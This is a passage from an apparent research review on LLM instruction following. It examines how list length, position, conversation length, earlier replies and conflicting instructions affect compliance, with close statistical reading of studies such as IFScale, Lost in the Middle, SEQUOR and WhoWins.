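Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, introduced a test called IFScale for much longer lists. The model has to write a business report that includes every word on a list, and each word counts as one instruction. They tested 20 models on lists of 10 to 500 words, in steps of ten, with five runs at each length. With 500 words on the list, even the best model included only 68% of them.

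Jaroslawicz and colleagues measured primacy by dividing the error rate in the last third of the list by the error rate in the first third. A ratio above 1 means the model missed late words more often. The ratio was close to 1 in short lists and peaked at around 150 to 200 words. Beyond 300 words it fell, mostly to between 1.0 and 1.5. They conclude that models favour early instructions most when they start to have difficulty with the list, and that errors are spread more evenly once the list is too long for them to handle.

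The fall in the ratio does not by itself show that position matters less in very long lists. Suppose a model misses 5% of the early words and 10% of the late ones, so the ratio is 2 and the gap is 5 percentage points. If it misses 60% of the early words and 80% of the late ones in a longer list, the ratio drops to 1.33 but the gap grows to 20 points. Once a model misses 60% of the early words, the ratio can't exceed 1.67, because the model can miss at most 100% of the late ones.

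Even a ratio of 1.5 can be a substantial bias. A model that includes 68% of the words overall would miss about 26% of those in the first third and 38% of those in the last, if the middle third were halfway between.

For short lists, the ratio is calculated from very few errors. Five runs with ten words each give 50 required words per model, or about 17 in each third. A strong model might miss one or two of the 50, or none, so these results are weak evidence that a particular model has no bias in short lists.

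Kutomanov also points out that the test recorded whether a word appeared in the report but not where. The data therefore can't distinguish a model that worked down the list and finished its report too early from one that overlooked the late words from the start. This matters because some models wrote very little. When given 500 words to include, OpenAI's o3 wrote reports of only about 1,500 tokens.

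### The length of a list and the place in it

Most experiments vary the length of the list and the position of instructions together. Only a list of at least 100 instructions has a 100th, so poor compliance with that instruction could come from its position or from the list's length. Kutomanov's word-replacement test was designed to separate the two.

Kutomanov gave GPT-4o mini 2,958 copying tasks, each with 1 to 256 replacement rules such as "lake -> stone", usually listed in random order. He recorded 642,430 individual replacements and estimated how the chance of a correct replacement depended on the number of rules, the rule's place in the list, the length of the text, the word's place in the text and the share of words that needed replacing.

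He measured each effect in logits. The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). At 95% compliance the odds are 19 to 1 and the logit is 2.94. At 50% the odds are even and the logit is 0. Logits are convenient because the statistical model adds up the effects of the factors, and a sum of logits always converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

Each doubling of the list's length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.43 logits, whichever rule was being applied. A rule's position in the list had a separate effect. Success was almost equal across the first eight rules, but it was 1.05 logits lower for rules 65 to 128 than for the first rule. That drop would reduce a 95% success rate (2.94 logits) to about 87% (1.89 logits).

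The same loss looks very different at other starting points:

| Compliance before | Compliance after losing 1.05 logits | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 2 |
| 95% | 87% | 8 |
| 80% | 58% | 22 |
| 50% | 26% | 24 |

The penalty for appearing late in the list grew by a factor of about 1.7 each time a rule's position number doubled. It did not shrink for the last rules, even though they were closest to the text the model had to copy. List length still mattered more than position. In lists of 65 to 128 rules, length alone caused a loss of about 2.8 logits, so position accounted for only about a quarter of the total loss for the latest rules.

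For example, suppose GPT-4o mini applies each rule in a list of eight correctly 99% of the time. Expanding the list to 128 rules doubles its length four times, which lowers accuracy by about 1.7 logits. If nothing else changes, the model then applies the first rule correctly about 95% of the time and one of the last about 86%. Moving that later rule to the top would raise its rate to about 95%, but not back to 99%.

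Kutomanov used these estimates to calculate the model's instruction capacity. Each additional rule lowers the success rate, measured in logits, because it makes the list longer and takes a later place. He added up these reductions until the success rate fell to the chosen target. With a target of 95%, the capacity was about 37 or 38 rules, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text had to be replaced.

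These figures don't apply directly to a museum's system message. Replacing a word is much simpler than keeping a friendly tone or a word limit, and the rules in the test don't affect one another. Separating the effect of length from that of place also assumes that the two effects add up in logits. The results are for one small model from 2024.

### Does load explain the disagreement?

The studies could be reconciled if order mattered only when a model had more instructions than it could handle. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. GPT-4o mini's performance barely dropped over the first eight rules, Elder and colleagues found no consistent pattern in lists of up to ten, and the ratio in IFScale was close to 1 in short lists. The table of logits gives a further reason to expect this pattern. When a model follows nearly every instruction, even a sizeable bias lowers its compliance by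 only a point or two, but the same bias becomes obvious once other difficulties have lowered compliance.

The number of instructions can't fully explain the effect, because Zeng and colleagues found a large one with only seven constraints. Those seven were hard to meet together, and Llama 3 8B met little more than half of them. The larger Llama 3 70B needed nine constraints before it showed a clear preference. This suggests that the effect depends on how difficult the instructions are for the particular model, and that their number is only a rough guide to that difficulty.

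Difficulty alone does not reliably predict a bias, however. In Elder and colleagues' test, Mixtral 8x7B followed only 39% of instructions in lists of ten, yet the five models showed no common pattern. If bias appeared when a model began to miss instructions, it should peak at shorter lists in weaker models. In IFScale, Llama 4 Scout's accuracy fell steeply from the start, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro remained almost perfect up to 150 words or more. But Jaroslawicz and colleagues report a peak at around 150 to 200 words for nearly all the models, and they suspect a limitation of the models' common architecture. The peak for the strongest models is uncertain, since a model that misses 1% of 150 words makes only one or two errors per report.

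Load also doesn't explain why models lean in different directions. Purpura and colleagues gave all seven models prompts of the same kinds and lengths, and some favoured early constraints while others favoured late ones. The researchers suggest that the models favouring late constraints may share a design called mixture of experts, in which only some parts of the network process each token, but they could not check this for Gemini and Claude because the companies do not publish the designs.

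Load therefore probably affects how visible an order effect is, while the direction of the effect depends on the model and the task. Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of measure, because a preference for hard constraints first is a different effect from a preference for early places, and a model can show either one alone.

### Models released in 2026

The best evidence on newer models comes from *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026). Vasileva tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on writing tasks with 1 to 12 compatible constraints. The constraints came from 36 types that a program could check, and their order was random in each prompt.

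A constraint's position had almost no relationship with whether a model met it. The average size of the correlation was 0.029, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and some correlations were positive while others were negative. The models met about 41% of constraints in lists of eight. At that rate, a correlation of 0.029 would mean a drop of about 4 percentage points from the first position to the last, if compliance fell steadily.

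This small effect can't be due to the test being too easy. GPT-5.5 was the best model by a wide margin, but it met only 79.8% of the constraints overall. When it was given seven constraints, fewer than half of its replies met them all. Claude Opus 4.7 fell below half with six constraints, and twelve of the 15 models did so with three or fewer. Many of the models therefore failed often, but still showed little sign of favouring one end of the list.

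The correlations could miss position effects in individual models. If each correlation pools all the models, primacy in one model and recency in another would cancel out. Some models also seem to have failed whole replies at once, which affects every position equally and makes a position effect harder to detect. Gemini 3.1 Pro met 42.1% of individual constraints and met every constraint in 39.4% of its replies. The second figure would be far lower if failures were independent. The model also left out the required answer tags in about half of its replies, so the program had to score those replies in full.

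Vasileva concludes that "no selection or arrangement of constraints mitigates the collapse" in the share of replies that meet every constraint. Her position test supports only part of this. It shows that models followed constraints about equally often at each position on average, but that would also be true of the invented Model Q, whose results improved by 20 points when the hard constraint came first. Testing the claim about arrangement would require giving the models she tested the same constraints in hard-to-easy and easy-to-hard order, as Zeng and colleagues did with older models.

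Newer models also seem to handle additional instructions better, at least when these apply to another part of the text. *LIFT* (2026) measured how well models met the constraints on one section of a document as the other sections gained more constraints. Each step up in the number of constraints elsewhere lowered the scores of Claude Opus 4.8 by 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.7%, GPT-5.5 by 1.5% and the much smaller GPT-5 nano by 5.5%. If order effects show up mainly when a model struggles to follow all its instructions, they should be harder to find in the larger models unless the lists are longer or the constraints more difficult.

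According to *ComplexIF* (2026), leading models now get nearly perfect scores on single-message tests such as IFEval, but they still struggle when constraints build up over several turns. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met all the constraints in only 48.4% of the multi-turn tasks that a program could check, and the average was 25.1%. These scores do not separate the effect of order from the other difficulties of a long conversation. But Zeng and colleagues found their largest order effects when constraints arrived over several turns, so such effects seem more likely to appear in 2026 models during conversations than with short lists in a single message.

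## Instructions buried in long prompts and conversations

In a real product, a list of rules may come before thousands of words of documents or dozens of exchanges with a user. The best-known evidence that models lose track of material in the middle of a long prompt comes from a 2023 experiment that tested whether they could find facts, but following an instruction takes more than finding it.

### The U-shaped curve of 2023

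Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, gave models two tasks. In the first, a model had to answer a question using 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia, only one of which contained the answer. The 2,655 questions were real Google searches. Liu and colleagues moved the passage with the answer to different places and left the other passages in the same order. With 20 passages, the models gave a correct answer this often:

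| Place of the answer | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% |
| LongChat 13B | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude 1.3 | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell by 22 points as the answer moved from the first passage to the tenth, then partly recovered, forming a U-shaped curve. With the answer in the tenth passage, the model did slightly worse than with no passages, when it answered 56.1% of the questions correctly from memory. Accuracy varied much less for Claude 1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct, by about 4 points from best to worst.

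The second task tested only search. The prompt listed up to 300 pairs of random identifiers, and the model was given one identifier and had to return its partner. Claude 1.3 was almost perfect wherever the pair was in the list, but a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a longer context window fell to 45.6% accuracy at the worst position. When Liu and colleagues put the identifier before the list as well as after it, the same model made no mistakes. These models process text in order, so they could now use the identifier while processing the list. Putting the question both before and after the Wikipedia passages made little difference.

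### How much of the curve remains

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 20 documents on newer models, using 500 questions per language and putting the answer in the same five places. In English, the gap between the best and worst place was 6.8 points for the very small Qwen3 1.7B. For seven larger models, including DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.2, it was between 2.1 and 3.5 points, even with reasoning mode off.

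The questions came from a different collection, so the gaps aren't strictly comparable with GPT-3.5 Turbo's 22 points. But a gap of 2.1 points is only about ten questions in 500, and the highest of five scores will usually be slightly above the lowest even if position has no effect. Some gaps in other languages were larger, such as 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic.

Twenty short passages are not much text for a current model. McKinnon (2025), in *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepts more than a million tokens, on documents up to nearly that length. The model found all 26 facts he asked for, wherever they were in the document. But with so few facts, a model that misses 11% of facts on average would still find all 26 about one time in twenty.

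The shape of the curve also depends on how much the prompt fills the context window, which is the most text a model can accept. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, tested six open models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B. When the prompt filled no more than half of the window, all six did worse if the fact they needed was in the middle. When it filled more, the advantage of the beginning faded, and accuracy depended mainly on how close the fact was to the end.

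Facts are also harder to find when the question shares no words with them. Kutomanov describes a test called NoLiMa that removed these shared words. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of 13 models scored less than half what they had scored on short prompts, and GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. Instructions often share no words with the user's question either. For example, a visitor who asks a museum's chatbot about ships uses none of the words in its rule about opening hours.

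### Finding an instruction and giving it enough weight

In Liu and colleagues' tasks, the model could use the question to work out what to look for. No question points it to a buried instruction, which it has to apply while answering something else, so buried instructions might be easier to miss than buried facts. But the opposite might be true, since developers train models to follow instructions, and Elder and colleagues found no general dip in the middle of the short lists they tested.

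A model can also find an instruction but not follow it, because something else in the prompt has more influence on the reply. Suppose the museum's rule about opening hours is 30 exchanges back, and the model follows it in 60 of 100 replies. A tester needs two more measurements to find out why it fails in the other 40.

The first is how often the model complies when the rule comes immediately before the visitor's question. If it complies in 95 replies, it can clearly do what the rule asks. For the second, the tester copies the 100 long conversations and replaces the last question with "What must every answer end with?" If the model answers correctly in only 62 of them, its failures to comply come mostly from not finding the rule. If it answers correctly in 99, it can find the rule but often gives it too little weight.

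This test has a weakness, because the new question tells the model to look for the rule. A correct answer shows that the model can find the rule when asked, but not that it did so while writing its original reply. The tester can also put the rule in the last message, where it is easy to find, and vary only the competing text. If compliance still falls, the model is giving the rule too little weight.

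Veseli and colleagues made a similar comparison for facts. One of their texts stated that Julie is younger than Julian and that Samantha is younger than Julie. One question asked for a stated fact (is Julie younger than Julian?), and another required combining both facts (is Samantha younger than Julian?). Models that got the first question wrong did much worse on the second. When they got the first right, the effect of position largely disappeared. Position therefore seems to have affected mainly whether the models found the facts, although a model can get half of such yes-or-no questions right by guessing.

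### Instructions that accumulate

In *MMMT-IF*, Epstein, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested how well models follow instructions scattered through a conversation. They added formatting instructions, such as starting every sentence with the letter S, between the questions in 71 conversations about images, each with up to 20 questions. Each instruction applied until the end of the conversation. On average, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 81% of the instructions in force at the first turn and 64% at the twentieth.

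The number of instructions also grew, from one at the first turn to as many as six later. Claude followed 100% of instructions when there was one and 74% when there were six, while Gemini fell from 68% to 40%. Both declines are larger than the average decline over 20 turns, so the growing number of instructions could explain much of that average decline. But replies with six instructions also came later in the conversation, so the drops from one instruction to six are not due to the number of instructions alone.

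Epstein and colleagues then added a copy of all the instructions at the end of the prompt, leaving the conversations unchanged. This raised compliance by 22.3 points on average. Claude improved from 77.1% to 97.4%, so it could follow most of the instructions it had missed before. Gemini improved from 47.3% to 73.9%, so it still missed about a quarter of the instructions even when they were repeated at the end.

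Epstein and colleagues conclude that finding the scattered instructions was a large part of the difficulty. But repeating the instructions at the end of the prompt also makes them the most recent text and suggests that the user cares about them. The repetition could therefore help just as much if the model had found every instruction but given them too little weight.

*Multi-IF* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 models on 4,501 three-turn conversations in eight languages, and every model failed to follow instructions more often with each turn. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview fell from 87.7% at the first turn to 70.7% at the third. According to Kutomanov, each new turn added a requirement while the earlier ones stayed in force. The oldest instruction was only two user messages back, so the extra requirements are a more likely cause of the decline than distance.

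Some newer models' scores barely decline over three turns. In *CAPITU* (2026), a test in Brazilian Portuguese that also adds instructions at each turn, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 100%, 99% and 96%. But Qwen3 235B fell from 92% to 68%, even in reasoning mode.

*ComplexIF* varies the number of constraints and the length of the conversation independently to separate their effects. Its verifiable tasks have one to three constraints and four to ten user turns. The 14 models tested, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, met constraints from the opening message as often as those stated just before the final reply, and the length of the conversation had no detectable effect. But the share of tasks on which a model met every constraint fell from 33.4% with one constraint to 12.5% with three, even though models met individual constraints about equally often in both cases.

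### Conversations of fifty turns

Ten turns may be too few for distance to matter. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, simulated conversations of 50 turns, using constraints from real users such as "Don't use any pronouns." They tested ten open models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which did best. Another model judged whether each reply met every constraint in force. In a trial on replies written to satisfy or break a constraint, this judge was right about 94% of the time. Accuracy fell as follows between the first turn and the last:

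| Constraints | Average fall | Fall for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One, given at the start | 26% | up to 12% |
| Three, given at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at the start, two added later | 63% | 40% |

Canaverde and colleagues report these falls in their introduction as more than 11% for one constraint and more than 38% for several given together. The first figure appears to describe the best model and the second the average, so comparing them exaggerates the effect of adding constraints. The average falls were 26% for one constraint and 38% for several.

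The fall with a single constraint can't be due to a growing number of instructions. In another version of the test, a new constraint replaced the old one every ten turns, and accuracy returned to its first-turn level each time, even at turn 41. A long conversation therefore seems to do little harm when it comes before an instruction rather than after it. But accuracy often fell faster after a replacement than after the first turn.

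When constraints arrived one at a time, scores fell partly because three constraints are harder to meet together than one. But models also did worse with three constraints added gradually than with three given at the start. Two of the gradual constraints were newer than those given at the start, so age can't explain the difference. Canaverde and colleagues suggest that models have trouble retaining earlier constraints or combining them with new ones. Another possibility is that models imitate their earlier replies, which they wrote under fewer constraints.

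Some of the average fall may simply be due to truncation. When a conversation grew too long for a model's context window, the test kept only the most recent part, so an instruction from the first turn could disappear from the prompt. But truncation can't explain all of the fall, because accuracy still fell by 27% on average in a mixed version of the test that introduced every active constraint within the previous 15 turns.

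### Earlier replies that break the rule

Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, tested how much earlier replies matter. Their dataset, VerIFY, has 28 instructions, such as "Respond in one sentence." A conversation opens with one of them, continues with unrelated questions and answers, and ends with a question whose reply a program checks. Robinette and colleagues edited the earlier replies so that all of them obeyed the instruction or all of them broke it. They tested Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. These are Llama 3 70B's compliance rates:

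| Instruction appears in | Earlier replies | 10 turns | 25 turns | 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First message | All obey | 83.2% | 82.1% | 77.5% |
| First message | All break it | 58.9% | 31.1% | 16.1% |
| Every user message | All obey | 91.8% | 92.1% | 85.4% |
| Every user message | All break it | 75.7% | 53.2% | 31.4% |
| No message | All obey | 50.7% | 55.7% | 59.3% |

When the instruction appeared only in the first message, compliance fell by 6 points between 10 and 50 turns if the earlier replies obeyed it, and by 43 points if they broke it. The amount of text was about the same in both cases, so length alone lowered compliance much less than earlier replies that broke the instruction.

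The clearest evidence of underweighting comes from the results with the instruction in every user message. Llama 3 70B followed the instruction in only 31.4% of replies when its 49 earlier replies had broken it, compared with 85.4% when they had obeyed it. In both cases the instruction was in the final message, next to the question, so a failure to find it is unlikely to explain the difference.

When a user states a rule once and then accepts 49 replies that break it, a model might reasonably infer that the user no longer cares about the rule. But if the user repeats the rule in every message, the earlier replies give the model no good reason to ignore it, so imitating them is a bias.

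The effect of earlier replies may also help explain why distance made no difference in ComplexIF. GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the earlier replies in its verifiable conversations, and the tested models wrote only the last one. If those earlier replies mostly followed the constraints, they would have been good examples for the tested models. In SEQUOR, by contrast, each model had to continue from its own earlier replies, including any mistakes.

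Robinette and colleagues also tested six remedies. They inserted one reply that broke the instruction into a conversation that had obeyed it until then, let the model write the next four replies, and applied a remedy whenever it broke the instruction. They tried:

- repeating the instruction in the next user message
- explaining the mistake and repeating the instruction
- replacing the faulty reply in the conversation with a corrected one
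- replacing the whole conversation with a summary followed by the instruction
- giving an explanation, a corrected reply and the instruction together
- changing the attention calculation so that the instruction always has a fixed share of influence

The last remedy calculates attention separately over the instruction and the rest of the conversation, then adds the results with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. In 50-turn conversations, it raised Gemma 2 27B's compliance from 31.8% to 81.2%, compared with 79.3% for a summary and 76.4% for simple repetition. But the change to attention lowered Gemma 7B's compliance from 57.5% to 38.9%, partly because the model often avoided answering. Llama 3 70B started at 76.1%, and the most effective remedy, an explanation of the mistake, raised it to 86.1%.

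The improvement of up to 79% that Robinette and colleagues highlight is the relative gain for Gemma 2 27B, which started unusually low. After a single inserted mistake in a 50-turn conversation, it followed the instruction in 31.8% of cases, less than the 42.5% when all the earlier replies had broken the instruction. The other models had less compliance to recover, and their gains were much smaller.

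### Three kinds of distance

An instruction can be far from the words a model is writing in three ways: the number of turns since someone gave it (its age), the amount of text that follows it in the prompt, and the amount of the reply that the model has already written. If T tokens follow the instruction before the reply begins, T + t tokens separate it from the model's next token after t tokens of reply.

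These distances can differ greatly. If a visitor pastes a 50-page catalogue into his next message, the museum's rule is only one turn back but has a great deal of text after it. After 30 short exchanges, the rule is many turns back, with perhaps less text after it. If he asks for a 5,000-word guide in his first message, little text follows the rule in the prompt, but the rule will be thousands of words back by the time the model finishes.

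In MMMT-IF, SEQUOR and most of VerIFY's comparisons, the number of turns since an instruction and the amount of text since it increase together. VerIFY offers a rough way to separate them because it has two sets of conversations, one made from questions and answers and the other from everyday dialogue. When the earlier replies followed the instruction, the 50-turn conversations averaged about 4,700 tokens in the first set and 2,900 in the second. Llama 3 70B complied more often in the shorter conversations (88.9% against 77.5%), but Gemma 7B complied less often (55.7% against 62.9%). The subject matter differed too, so the comparison doesn't settle whether turns or text length matters. A cleaner test would divide the same text into 5 or 50 turns, then keep the number of turns fixed and lengthen each message.

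The length of the reply matters most for instructions that apply late in it. Kutomanov describes LongGenBench, a test in which models write texts of 16,000 tokens or more and must meet requirements at particular places in the text. Compliance falls noticeably after about 4,000 tokens, and Qwen2 72B met only 24% of these requirements at 16,000 tokens. In another experiment he cites, giving models a second task alongside their formatting instructions reduced compliance with requirements for the end of the reply by up to 50% but barely affected compliance with prohibitions.

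This kind of distance therefore affects the museum's rule about ending with the opening hours more than its rule about answering in English, which every English sentence the model writes reinforces. If visitors ask for longer answers as a conversation goes on, the model may start to leave out the hours even if it handles old instructions well. A tester can check this by asking for a short answer and a long one at the same point in the same conversation.

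## When two instructions conflict, does the first or the last win?

Two studies disagree about whether models favor the first or the last of two conflicting instructions. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConInstruct*, found that models were more likely to follow the later of two conflicting constraints in the same instruction. Laddha and colleagues found that models usually follow the first when both instructions are in one message, but often follow the later one when each has its own message.

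### How WhoWins sets up a conflict

Laddha and colleagues' test, WhoWins, has 1,080 scenarios, each with a task and up to five mutually exclusive instructions. Four groups of 240 scenarios concern, respectively, which tool to call first, where to write a file, how to format the output and in what order to run three steps. The other 120 concern whether to carry out an action or refuse it. Agents running Claude Opus 5 wrote the scenarios, and the researchers reviewed every batch.

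The instructions come from five sources. In one scenario, the task is to write the data that a program returns about a customer's accounts, and each source wants a different style for the field names:

| Source | Message | Style it asks for | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator policy | System | camelCase | accountId |
| Repository configuration | System | PascalCase | AccountId |
| User | User | kebab-case | account-id |
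| Result of reading a configuration file | Tool | SCREAMING_SNAKE_CASE | ACCOUNT_ID |
| Saved note from an earlier session | User | snake_case | account_id |

The sources appeared in this order, with the task between the tool result and the saved note. Qwen3 8B, with reasoning mode off, read the configuration file again and then used SCREAMING_SNAKE_CASE, so it followed neither the first nor the last instruction in the prompt. But the tool returns the same text each time, so calling it again made the file's instruction the most recent one.

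Laddha and colleagues tested 14 open models: five Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, seven Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8 to 122 billion, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They ran each Qwen model with reasoning mode off and on. The gpt-oss models always reason, so there were 26 configurations in total. A program scored all 1,887,356 replies.

The results are percentages of "decided" replies, meaning replies that carried out an option exactly one source had asked for. In the largest experiment, the share of usable replies that were decided ranged from 46% (gpt-oss-20b) to 86% (Qwen3.5 27B). In most of the rest, the model took no action or produced something the program could not classify.

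Because the options are equally reasonable, even a slight preference for one position could decide most replies. In a real prompt, one option often suits the task better, so order may matter less.

### One message or two

One experiment changes only the boundaries between messages, keeping the wording, role and order of the text the same. In 270 scenarios, the user's instruction conflicts with the saved note. Both come before the task, either in the same message as the task or in separate user messages. Each layout also appears with the two instructions in the opposite order.

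The table shows how often the first instruction won in some of the configurations:

| Model | Reasoning mode | One message | Separate messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Off | 86.7% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | On | 72.4% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | On | 94.7% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | On | 79.6% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | Off | 90.1% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | On | 84.5% | 36.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | On | 76.3% | 53.4% |
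| gpt-oss-120b | On | 75.1% | 53.2% |

In all 26 configurations, the first instruction won 72% to 95% of decided replies when both instructions were in one message, but only 23% to 63% when they were in separate messages. Its share fell in every configuration, by 20 points for the two gpt-oss models and by as much as 61 points for Qwen3.5 9B. Laddha and colleagues split the scenarios into two halves, and in each half every configuration showed both the first instruction's advantage within one message and the drop in its share when the instructions were in separate messages.

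The result was similar when the operator's policy and the repository configuration were both in the system message. The second line won only 11% to 36% of decided replies. The task was in a separate message, so the first line's advantage doesn't depend on the task being in the same message.

When the two instructions came in separate messages, the later one clearly won in eight of the ten Qwen 3 configurations. In Qwen 3.5, the later instruction won in eight of 14 configurations, but the first won for the two smallest models and for the 27B and 122B models when their reasoning mode was off.

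The gpt-oss models were close to even, which shows only that order made little difference on average. They didn't necessarily choose at random. A model that always followed the user and ignored the saved note would also score 50%, because each comes first half the time. So would a model that always preferred one of the two options.

Both messages have the user role, so the later one should win under OpenAI's 2025 rule. By that rule, gpt-oss chose wrongly in slightly more than half of its decided replies. But according to its own text, the note comes from an earlier session, which is a reason to prefer the user's instruction even when the note comes last.

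Turning on reasoning mode reduced the first instruction's advantage within one message for 10 of the 12 Qwen models, for example from 87% to 73% for Qwen3 8B, but did not remove it for any of them. The two modes also used different sampling settings, which control how randomly a model picks its words, so reasoning may not explain the whole change.

### Where the task comes

In a larger experiment, instructions from two of three sources (the user, a tool result and a saved note) conflicted. Each instruction had its own message, and the task came before, between or after the two. Qwen 3 followed the later instruction in 69% to 89% of decided replies, Qwen 3.5 in 60% to 81%, and gpt-oss in 51% to 58%.

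The Qwen models favoured the later instruction more strongly here than in the previous experiment, which always put the task last. The place of the task explains much of the difference. These are the later instruction's shares for Qwen 3 with reasoning mode off:

| Model | Later instruction follows the task | Both instructions precede the task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 86.3% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 92.5% | 63.2% |
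| Qwen3 4B | 91.2% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 91.5% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 96.1% | 74.8% |

Across both reasoning modes, putting the task last reduced the later instruction's share by 17 to 29 points for Qwen 3 and by 3 to 35 points for Qwen 3.5. The share also fell by 6 and 11 points for the gpt-oss models, but those drops could be due to chance.

Laddha and colleagues suggest that a model may read an instruction after the task as a correction to an earlier one. Suppose a museum employee asks for one paragraph, tells the model to describe a painting, and then asks for two paragraphs. The request for two paragraphs looks like a change of mind. If both length instructions come before the task, they look more like background rules, and the second less obviously replaces the first.

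A simpler explanation is that the model may favour the most recent text, whether or not it looks like a correction. Each of these prompts contains only the two instructions and the task, so when the later instruction follows the task, it is also the last thing the model reads before replying. A tester could separate these explanations by adding a neutral message at the end, such as "The museum opens at ten." If the later instruction kept its advantage, that advantage would not come from being last.

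Most instructions in WhoWins are a single line, but real prompts usually surround an instruction with other text. Laddha and colleagues therefore also tested 50 of the tool and file scenarios with each instruction in the middle of a realistic user request, configuration file or page of notes, and with the task at the end. The later instruction won more than half of decided replies in 25 of the 26 configurations, including 67% for gpt-oss-20b and 61% for gpt-oss-120b. The near-even result for gpt-oss therefore seems to hold only for short, bare instructions.

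The surrounding text affected other models differently. It raised the later instruction's share by 25 points for Qwen3.5 122B with reasoning mode off, but lowered it by 10 points for Qwen3 8B with reasoning mode on. The texts also added length and project details, so the experiment can't show which change caused the shifts.

### Three or more conflicting instructions

An agent may receive several conflicting instructions at once, and the results for pairs do not determine which will win. Laddha and colleagues show this with two imaginary models that rank instructions A, B and C in different ways:

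| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible rankings, best first | A, B, C (50%); B, A, C (20%); C, B, A (30%) | A, B, C (20%); B, A, C (50%); C, A, B (30%) |
| A beats B | 50% | 50% |
| A beats C | 70% | 70% |
| B beats C | 70% | 70% |
| A wins against both others | 50% | 20% |
| B wins against both others | 20% | 50% |

The two models give the same results in every two-way test, but when all three instructions are present, A wins most often in Model 1 and B wins most often in Model 2. More two-way tests would not reveal the difference, because it depends on which preferences occur together.

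The researchers therefore used the real results of two-way conflicts to forecast conflicts among three and five sources, then compared the forecasts with what the models did. On their scale, a forecast that gives every instruction the same chance scores 0%, and one based on how often each source won, for each set of sources in each order, scores 100%.

Forecasts based only on the order of the instructions scored between 50% and 62% for Qwen 3, but 1% and 27% for gpt-oss-20b. Adding whether each instruction came before or after the task raised the scores to between 60% and 76% for Qwen 3, and to 6% and 32% for gpt-oss-20b. Order therefore explains much of what Qwen 3 does in larger conflicts but little of what gpt-oss-20b does.

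Even the forecast that scores 100% was correct about which instruction won in only 44% to 70% of replies, because the outcome also varied between scenarios and between repeated runs. So a developer who knows the order of the instructions still can't reliably predict which one a particular reply will follow.

### Why ConInstruct found the opposite

He and colleagues used GPT-4o to add six kinds of constraints to each of 100 writing and question-answering tasks. The resulting instructions averaged 139 words. GPT-4o then wrote new constraints that contradicted existing ones, and human annotators checked them. For example, one instruction called for an email of exactly five sentences, and a new sentence at the end required at least ten.

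To test the effect of order, the researchers put a new constraint either before or after the original constraint it contradicted. They used 100 instructions each for conflicts between content requirements, between keywords and between phrases. Models followed each constraint more often when it came second, so a general preference for the original or the new constraint can't explain the result.

This contradicts the one-message result in WhoWins, but the two tests differ in several ways:

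| | WhoWins, one message | ConInstruct, order test |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the study | Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss | Other models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5 |
| Conflict | Two values for one choice, such as two tools | Content, keyword or phrase requirements |
| Surrounding text | Only the task and a source label | A long instruction with several other constraints |
| Place of the task | After both instructions | At the start, in the published example |
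| Scoring | Program | GPT-4o |

Scoring errors are unlikely to explain the disagreement. GPT-4o, as the judge, agreed with human annotators in 90 of 100 cases. If 10% of its judgments were wrong regardless of the order of the constraints, a true difference of 30 points would shrink to 24 but not reverse. A reversal would require the errors to depend on which constraint came first.

The position of the task is a more promising explanation. WhoWins tested instructions before and after the task in separate messages, but when two instructions shared a message, both came before the task. So the paper tested nothing directly comparable to an instruction that opens with the task and ends with a contradiction.

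A rough calculation suggests that moving the task could change which instruction wins within one message. When the two instructions were in separate messages, putting the later one after the task raised its share for Qwen3 14B, with reasoning mode off, from 74.8% to 96.1%, a gain of 2.1 logits. Within one message, the later instruction won only 15.4% of decided replies. The same gain would raise that to about 60%, enough to reverse the result. For Qwen3 4B, the calculation gives about 40%, so the first instruction would still win. Both estimates assume that the task's position has the same effect in logits within one message as between messages, which nobody has tested.

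The form of the new constraint could matter too. A contradictory sentence at the end of a finished paragraph can look like an afterthought that replaces what came before, while two short lines next to each other don't look that way. The results could also differ because of the models, since no model appears in both studies.

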